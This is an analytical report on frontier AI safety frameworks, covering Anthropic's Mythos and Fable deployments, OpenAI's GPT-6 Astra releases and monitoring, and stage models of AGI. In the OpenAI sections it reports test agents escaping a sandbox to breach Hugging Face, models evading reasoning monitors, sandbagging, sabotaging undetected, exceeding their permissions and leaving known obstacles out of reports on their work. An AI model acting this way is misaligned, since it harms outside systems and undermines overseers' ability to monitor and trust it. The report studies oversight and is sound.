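With separate thresholds, Anthropic no longer has to say how advanced a model is overall, so it relies less on the assumption of a single development path. Within chemistry and biology, the numbering still suggests a fixed order, in which models can help with known weapons before they can help with new ones. That order is plausible for a general model that learns from published text, which covers the known methods. It is less plausible for a specialised biological model, which might help an expert design a new toxin but be unable to guide anyone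 through making a known one.

### One model, two deployments

Anthropic revealed its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public, partly because it was so good at getting past cybersecurity defences. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of the same model, even though it was more capable than any model the company had previously made generally available (Fortune, 2026). Mythos 5 is the version without Fable's safeguards. Anthropic later updated both to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

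Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same underlying model, so a capability threshold cannot distinguish them. They differ in what a user can get out of that model. Anthropic could therefore judge Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release and Fable 5 acceptable without contradicting itself. In this case the stage, meaning how widely the company has opened access, applies to each deployment rather than to the model.

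Testers need Mythos to find out what the model can do, and Fable to find out whether the safeguards hold. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* pointed out that if users can easily get around those safeguards, Fable carries much of the risk that kept Mythos from the public. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without Fable's classifiers, so Anthropic has to protect the weights to the standard that Mythos needs, even if most of its customers only use Fable.

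Safeguards can also make a model harder to assess from outside. According to Fortune, Anthropic faced criticism for quietly downgrading certain requests to Fable 5, and said within days that it would change course. A tester can recognize an open refusal as a safeguard, but may mistake a silently degraded answer for a lack of ability. This weakens every negative result as evidence that the model lacks a capability. Customers also cannot tell whether they are getting the model they pay for.

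The arrangement also gained time. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October 2026 that the company had held Mythos back for four months. Fable 5 came out only two months after the April announcement, so the four months presumably began earlier, while Mythos was still an internal model.

Rules that apply at general release work poorly for a pair of versions like Fable and Mythos. In the week before Fable's release, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the US government new models 30 days before general release. That request clearly covers Fable. It less clearly covers a version like Mythos, which a company could offer to selected customers indefinitely without releasing it generally.

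### The delays of November 2026

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, moved the gate to before a model exists. He argued that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies needed to slow down enough to do it safely. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. The company wanted more time to protect its weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

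Press accounts differed on whether Anthropic had also paused the release of finished models. An Associated Press story, published by WPXI as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, mentioned only the training delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six weeks as a release delay. Scripps News and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* treated the training delay and the release pause as separate decisions.

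The essay's wording, which Johnson quotes at length, supports the last version. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which had fallen short of the standard that more capable models require. He also wrote that the company had limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. So there were three delays, and the six weeks applied only to pretraining. The pause in releases had no stated end date.

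None of the three depended on a test showing that a model had crossed a capability threshold. For the releases, Anthropic assumed that its newer models needed better protection, tested the protection and found it inadequate. Before pretraining there was no model to test, so the company could only ask whether its security and training methods would be ready for whatever model resulted. This avoids the weakness of negative results, but it leaves the company to decide what counts as ready.

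During the delay, according to Mathur, Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued, according to Business Today, so the company was still looking for better methods.

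Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because of AI itself. At that speed, the same safety work has to fit into half the time. Investors did not seem alarmed by the cost. WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares, which had been on the market for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% that day. One day's price is weak evidence, but it bears on a hope that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, expressed at the time of Opus 4 in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He hoped that the wider industry might follow if Anthropic could restrain itself without losing money.

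Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new model that "advances the frontier" to help build its successors (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). During the wait, staff may use the model for safety, alignment and security work once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. Amodei said that current systems could not yet do this alone but might be able to soon, and he proposed a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days.

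The wait raises the problem of overall rankings again, because someone has to decide which models advance the frontier. A model that outperformed its predecessors only at designing training experiments might score barely higher on a broad average, yet it could speed up work on a successor.

In the same essay, Amodei called for government agencies, or organisations they license, to carry out mandatory tests of frontier models. Regulators could block a commercial release, internal use or further training if the risk was unacceptable. Companies would have to assess security, monitoring and alignment before they began training. Amodei also wanted the law to stop models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, whereas OpenAI proposed in the same year to set development limits by perplexity. Amodei's proposal would legally require every developer to make the kind of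 stop that Anthropic no longer promised to make alone. He argued that voluntary commitments leave the public exposed if even one company ignores them.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory testing but doubts that it would change much by itself, because the leading companies already test their models and already use outside testers. What matters is whether a bad result can stop a release, and he wants Anthropic to explain how a law would ensure that. He also expects that a company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without being candid in them. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic and could check such reports against what the company actually does. But thezvi says that the companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

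## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: one model released with restrictions, one withheld

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had judged able to break into many well-protected systems without human guidance. Later that month it shelved an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Both models were subject to a policy based on capability thresholds. OpenAI restricted the first model because of the threshold it had reached, but withheld the second because of how it behaved.

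### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI first published its policy in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it could greatly strengthen existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

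A model at High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protection before leadership decides.

The word "sufficiently" leaves the policy open to wide interpretation. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the second version's attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But it criticized the passages on safeguards because they generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

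OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It does not seem to have published the new version by late November, when it was still classifying models as High or Critical. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document that explains how its practices fit Californian and European rules and keeps the framework as the foundation of those practices.

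### From High to Critical

| Date | Model | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, before release | Possibly Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI could not rule it out |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Test results |
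| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High in AI self-improvement | Test results |

ChatGPT agent could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause serious biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. Bloomberg Government reported that by December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a High risk. OpenAI then treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity.

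A precautionary Critical designation is more disruptive to the developer than a High one, which mostly inconveniences customers. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, based on a few days of internal tests and the views of experts. Because Critical also applies to development, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until it met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

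Three and a half weeks later OpenAI was sure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the definition of Critical in cybersecurity, which a model meets if it can do either of two things:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention
- devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

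Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for publicly known flaws. It might have seen some of those flaws during training, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws disclosed only recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two other flaws that were previously unknown. In expert-led tests, it also broke through the defences of a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system.

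This is firmer evidence than Anthropic had for Opus 4, because a working attack shows that the model has the ability. Applying the definition still took some judgement, because it refers to "many" systems and the published examples from the expert tests cover one browser and one operating system.

The framework allows models to cross thresholds in different fields in any order. OpenAI's models reached High in biology seven months before they reached it in cybersecurity, then reached Critical in cybersecurity before High in self-improvement. If OpenAI had waited for signs of self-improvement before testing seriously for advanced hacking, it would have tested too late.

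### A breach during testing

In July 2026, before OpenAI had classified any model as Critical, agents it was testing escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are models that pursue a task through many steps on their own, and OpenAI was testing how well these could hack. They were built on an unreleased OpenAI model other than Astra.

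A check at public release comes too late to prevent this kind of harm, because the damage happened during a test. The framework also requires safeguards during development, but only for Critical models, so that requirement did not apply.

Good elicitation adds to the danger because it involves giving a model tools and removing its safeguards, and such a model would do the most damage if it escaped. The models in OpenAI's own tests had weaker safeguards than its public products at the time. Based on tests it ran after the breach, OpenAI believes the public products' safeguards would have prevented it.

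Monitoring also had gaps. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on employees' use of its models and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

OpenAI responded to the breach, to the first results from Astra and to a later escape with a series of pauses:

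| Reason | What OpenAI stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| The July breach | Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Until each kind of work met new security rules |
| The breach and the early Astra results | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
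| A model in training reached the internet on 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |

The last figure comes from ITHome, a Chinese technology news site. In November, Anthropic delayed a model it had not yet begun to train, whereas OpenAI mostly interrupted work already under way.

In the new monitoring system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the investigators find that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, the system alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

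Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July incident through the new system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI designed the system after studying the incident. The September escape was a fairer test. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the model had already got through network defences that OpenAI had spent two months strengthening.

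### Access to Astra

Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's staff could use it. On 3 September the company began releasing it, at first only to selected organisations, according to a summary by the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). Wider access followed, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

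The public version helps with defensive work, such as checking code for security flaws, but refuses to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of those flaws (Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*). OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work. Other defenders could get access later through Daybreak Blue, part of a programme for trusted users. As with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, these deployments use the same underlying model with different safeguards.

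When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would get at least one forbidden answer about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Beyond these refusals, classifiers check for misuse, and the model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

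Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these safeguards may slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security. When an action is flagged, users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, may be able to review it and continue, but for API customers the task stops.

### What one stage can teach the next

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from the summer of how an early deployment stage can help. OpenAI gave some employees access to a model built for long tasks, and it failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and monitoring, and then let a limited group use the model again.

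The stages of Astra's release test different things. Skilled defenders with few restrictions can learn how well the model finds flaws and whether it helps them fix any. They can learn much less about the public version's refusals, because their configuration is looser and they have no reason to behave like criminals. The general public will test the refusals thoroughly, but public use cannot show what Astra would do for someone who got past all of them or stole the weights.

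The size of a test also limits which faults it can detect. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A sample that large is good for comparing common faults but can miss rare ones. If a fault never appeared in 54,000 tasks, the rule of three, a standard rule of thumb in statistics, would give an upper limit of 3 in 54,000, or one in 18,000, for its true rate, with 95% confidence. Ten million tasks by the public could therefore still produce more than 500 cases. This calculation assumes that the public will set the same kinds of tasks as OpenAI's staff, which is unlikely.

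An early deployment stage without incidents is evidence of safety only if monitors would have detected a problem. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. When instructed to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to hide its behavior. The results make an absence of alarms less informative than it was for earlier models, though they do not show that Astra hides anything in normal use.

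### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than earlier ones in some respects, according to an AFP report in Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did not yet do well enough at staying within its assigned scope and permissions, or at telling users what work it had done.

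Neither fault is a dangerous capability as the framework defines it. A model that exceeds its permissions may be no better at hacking than one that respects them, and the framework has no level above Critical that GPT-6.1 Astra could have reached. Capability still mattered because it determined how much damage the faults could do. A weak model that ignores its instructions may delete the wrong file, while one that can break into well-protected systems may harm another company. For this reason, OpenAI's requirements for Critical models cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by people.

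To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had used the hardest tasks from the test that led to the Hugging Face breach and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to reach these targets in 56% of the tests. GPT-6 Astra never did, and OpenAI called it its most aligned model to date.

On 28 September the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published test results in which, according to Thanh Niên, GPT-6 Astra departed from safety rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

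Both sets of results can be correct. A model might leave the security systems around a difficult test alone and still break the rules in another kind of task. It might also behave better when it recognises a test, and thezvi considers GPT-6 Astra very good at recognising them. Ranking the two models by alignment therefore requires specifying the situation, and ranking them by overall capability poses the same difficulty.

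OpenAI has not published a limit on how often a model may exceed its permissions, so outsiders cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed the same review. OpenAI gave up a planned release when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which is some evidence that it will act on bad results. It did not withhold the whole generation, and sold a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

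### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, together with GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as better at professional and scientific work than GPT-6 Astra, with prices 20% lower. The system card, which thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes at length, describes the changes that bear on safety:

- OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened the containment of models in training and testing.
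- It found that both models had become easier to jailbreak, and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.
- It tightened access to the version with fewer refusals on cybersecurity, which at launch was to go only to a smaller group with separate approval, called Daybreak Red.

Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Poor reporting was one of the two faults Jain had named in GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI had evidently not fixed it completely. The comparisons thezvi quotes are all with GPT-6 Astra, not the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so they do not show how much had improved since September. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

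It was the first model OpenAI had released at the High level for AI self-improvement. Under the company's framework, a model reaches that level if it is as useful to each OpenAI researcher as a strong mid-career research engineer would have been in 2024. OpenAI relied on five tests, including diagnosing why real research experiments had failed and shortening the training time of a small language model. GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach the threshold.

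At this threshold, unlike those in the other two fields, the model under review may help produce the evidence on which the next review depends. OpenAI's threat model includes a research agent that alters evaluation code or test results, or gives researchers a misleading account of an experiment. The damage might look like ordinary work and go unnoticed until the company relied on that work to judge a later model.

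Outside testers disagreed about the model's abilities in biology. OpenAI's own tests showed little improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found improvements in some areas and declines in others. thezvi suspects that Astra recognised some of the tests and held back. That is possible, but the testers may also have measured different skills, since a model can improve in one part of biology and decline in another. In cybersecurity, where GPT-6.2 Astra was already at the top level, thezvi suggests that OpenAI may need a higher one. Without it, further gains in hacking ability don't change a model's level under the framework.

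### Three stages, each with a review

On 18 November, the day after this release, OpenAI set out how it now controls a model from training onwards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages:

- **Research.** OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes with no live internet access.
- **Internal deployment.** Employees use the model for practical work. They can give it access to the company's code, its messages on Slack and parts of the internet.
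- **External deployment.** People and organisations outside the company can use it.

Before a model moves to the next stage, both the model and its safeguards need a safety review. Early in training, OpenAI cannot be confident that a model is aligned, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees or customers are using the model for real work, isolation would make it useless, so the company has to rely more on the model's own behaviour and on controls built into the product.

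The stages are based on access, so OpenAI does not need to rank its models on a single scale. A model that is safe enough for research may fail the next review for any of several reasons. But the scheme assumes that a model stays in the stage where OpenAI has put it. In July, the agents that broke into Hugging Face went from a research test to the outside world without either of the later reviews.

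OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of its research systems to find gaps before a model in training does. It has also built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In the September escape, detection and the start of human review took up to 18 minutes, so stopping the model's output faster would have made little difference unless detection and the decision to stop it were also faster.

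A review between stages does not address harm during a stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still working on the rules. Its first guidelines include limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and records of the model's actions that nobody can alter. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they do not cover either kind of deployment.

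### Who judges the evidence

At each of these gates, OpenAI designs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to proceed, and it earns money if it does. The November post says the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves it unclear when a review is required.

This is common in the industry. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve company policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most policies used discretionary wording for serious steps such as pausing development, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure only what companies have written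 down, so a company may do better or worse in practice.

Outsiders also have trouble finding out who does the checking inside OpenAI. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations.

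OpenAI can reply that it lets outsiders examine its models. The system card for GPT-6 Astra already had sections on alignment tests by AISI and by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Depending on the task, the evaluators may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible.

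- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- **METR** will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

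This kind of access answers part of the objection. An evaluator who sees only the finished model has to rely on the developer's account of training, but METR will be able to examine the run itself. A second opinion is also useful because AISI's results on GPT-6 Astra pointed the opposite way from OpenAI's, though AISI published them 25 days after the release began. OpenAI chose the four evaluators, and ITPro's account of the agreements doesn't mention any power for them to stop a training run or a release.

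## Levels of AGI: whether general capability comes in a fixed order of stages

OpenAI's three stages of access describe where a model runs and who can use it. A stage model of capability is the bolder claim that AI systems pass through a sequence of levels on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the point at which a system matches or exceeds a person at most tasks. If the sequence were fixed, a developer could tell from a system's level which dangerous abilities it already had and which were still to come. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both proposed levels, but only OpenAI's depend on different abilities appearing in a particular order.

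### Google DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard, and the paper classes each system as either narrow or general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
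|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

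A general system's rating is the level it meets or exceeds on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 ChatGPT wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but was still at the Emerging level in mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging overall.

"Levels of AGI" models its scheme on the levels of driving automation, to give people a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. The paper adds a separate scale of autonomy for deciding how people should use a system, running from no AI to a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but a designer may still choose a lower one for safety.

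The performance levels come in a fixed order by definition. A system at the 90th percentile on most tasks is also above the 50th percentile on those tasks, so any Expert system is also Competent. This order doesn't determine which abilities come first, and two Competent systems could have quite different strengths. Morris and colleagues warned that a system with strong knowledge of chemical engineering but weak ethical reasoning could be dangerous, and they asked developers to publish each model's mixture of levels.

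"Levels of AGI" rates systems on both performance and generality, so it doesn't put them all on one scale. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is Superhuman but narrow, while ChatGPT was general but only Emerging, so neither ranks above the other.

Morris and colleagues run into difficulty when they attach risks to levels. They associate Expert AGI with job losses, and Virtuoso AGI and above with most existential risks. Below Expert, they expect harm to come mainly from human misuse. A deployment rule based on a model's overall level would miss one that was Competent at most things but Expert at hacking. OpenAI flagged GPT-6 Astra under its cybersecurity threshold without having to decide how general the model was.

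Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark, and they left open which tasks should count. They wrote of "most" tasks in one place, but elsewhere suspected the required share would be very high, though below 100%. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to treating generality as all or nothing and proposed five degrees, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

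### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI showed its staff a different set of levels on 9 July 2024, according to PYMNTS. The names and definitions come from Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024):

1. **Chatbots** can hold a conversation.
2. **Reasoners** can solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate who has no tools.
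3. **Agents** can spend several days taking actions for a user.
4. **Innovators** can help with invention.
5. **Organizations** can do the work of an organisation.

OpenAI told its staff that it was at the first level and close to the second. Bloomberg reported that the levels were meant to track the company's progress and help people understand its thinking about safety. OpenAI planned to share them with investors and considered them a work in progress. It made release decisions under its Preparedness Framework.

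Each of OpenAI's levels names a different kind of ability, so their order is an empirical claim that could be false. AlphaFold fits the order poorly because it predicts protein structures better than the best scientists, which surely helps with invention, but cannot hold a conversation. OpenAI could reply that it was describing only general-purpose models like its own, but then the levels are one company's expectations for one technical route. Even on that route, a model might be able to find a new proof in an hour before it can work unsupervised for a week.

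*Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the upper levels describe superintelligence, although OpenAI was reportedly using them to measure progress towards human-level AI. The list does not mark where AGI begins, and a system could match people at most tasks and still fall short of level 5, because no single person can do the work of a whole organisation.

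### From levels to profiles

Some later proposals replace the single level with a profile, which scores each ability separately. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) explains the difference with two models. A ranking places one above the other, while a profile may show that the higher-ranked model is more accurate but worse at judging when it might be wrong.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on human test results. The definition has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI.

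| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so it ranks higher under any choice of weights. But their totals, 27 for GPT-4 and 57 for GPT-5, depend on the weights. If only the first three domains counted, GPT-5 would score 29 out of 30 and would seem close to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could be reasonable, and that a system could score 90 without being able to store new memories. They therefore recommend publishing the scores for every domain.

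Turning a profile into a level requires a rule, and the result depends heavily on the rule. GPT-5 averages 57% across the ten domains but reaches 50% in only five, so it meets a 50% threshold on average but not in "most" domains. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes levels that require a minimum score in every family of abilities. Under that rule, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would share the lowest level, because both score zero for memory storage.

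A gap in a model's capability profile may also matter less in practice than it seems to. Hendrycks and colleagues write that developers compensate for a model's weak memory by giving it a search tool or a very long text to consult, an expensive workaround that gives an illusion of generality. But for a risk assessment, an attacker who can use the workaround is as much of a concern as one whose model remembers things unaided.

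Google DeepMind published its own list in 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, name ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. Their method has three steps:

- Test the system on tasks that target each faculty and that its developers have not seen, with an independent party checking the results.
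- Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.
- Work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty.

*Levels of AGI* shares several authors with the framework by Burnell and colleagues, which still allows for something like levels. A system above the median person on all ten faculties should do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues illustrate this only with hypothetical systems, because good tests do not yet exist for faculties such as attention and metacognition.

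The two lists of ten differ. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as a full domain, whereas Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. Mathematics is worth a tenth of the points in the first list but isn't a separate faculty in the second. A model that improved only at mathematics would therefore make much clearer progress towards the first definition of AGI than the second. Both teams started from research on people, but Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to develop abilities that fit no human category.

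### How to test for a fixed order

Researchers can test a stage model with Guttman scaling, which the social scientist Louis Guttman developed in the 1940s. If test items form a perfect scale, anyone who passes a harder item also passes every easier one, as someone who can do long division can also subtract. Four items allow sixteen combinations of passes and failures, but only five fit a perfect scale: no passes, the easiest item only, the easiest two, the easiest three, or all four.

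Here are invented results for five systems on the first four of OpenAI's levels:

| System | Converses | Reasons | Acts for days | Innovates | Fits the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Yes |
| 2 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Yes |
| 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Yes |
| 4 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | No |
| 5 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | No |

System 4 can act for days but fails the reasoning test. System 5 can innovate but cannot act for days. Changing one cell in each row would make it fit, so the table has two violations among its 20 cells. Guttman's measure, called reproducibility, is the share of cells that agree with the scale:

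1 − 2/20 = 0.90

By convention, 0.90 is the minimum for calling something a scale. These results would just qualify, even though two of the five systems break the order.

A stricter way of counting errors lowers reproducibility to 0.80. It uses each system's number of passes to predict which items the system passed. System 4 has two passes, so the method predicts that it converses and reasons, which is wrong in two cells. The same happens with system 5, making four errors in 20 cells. Reproducibility can also be high without any real order. Guessing the most common result in each column would get 15 of the 20 cells right, or 0.75, mainly because every system converses and only one innovates.

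A reproducibility of 0.90 might be enough for a researcher summarising the data, but it is a poor standard for a gate, because the errors it allows are the cases a gate most needs to catch. For example, a developer that tested for innovation only in systems that could already act for days would never test system 5.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5 under the test

The scores from Hendrycks and colleagues allow an informal version of this test. With a pass mark of 5 points, GPT-4 passes in general knowledge and in reading and writing. GPT-5 passes in both, and in mathematics, reasoning and auditory processing. GPT-4 passes nothing that GPT-5 fails, so there are no violations and reproducibility is 1. A different pass mark would give the same result, because GPT-5 scores at least as high in every domain.

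This is weak support for a fixed order. Two systems can break the order only if each passes something the other fails, which is unlikely when one company built both and released the second more than two years after the first. A proper test needs models of similar age from different developers, along with some specialised systems.

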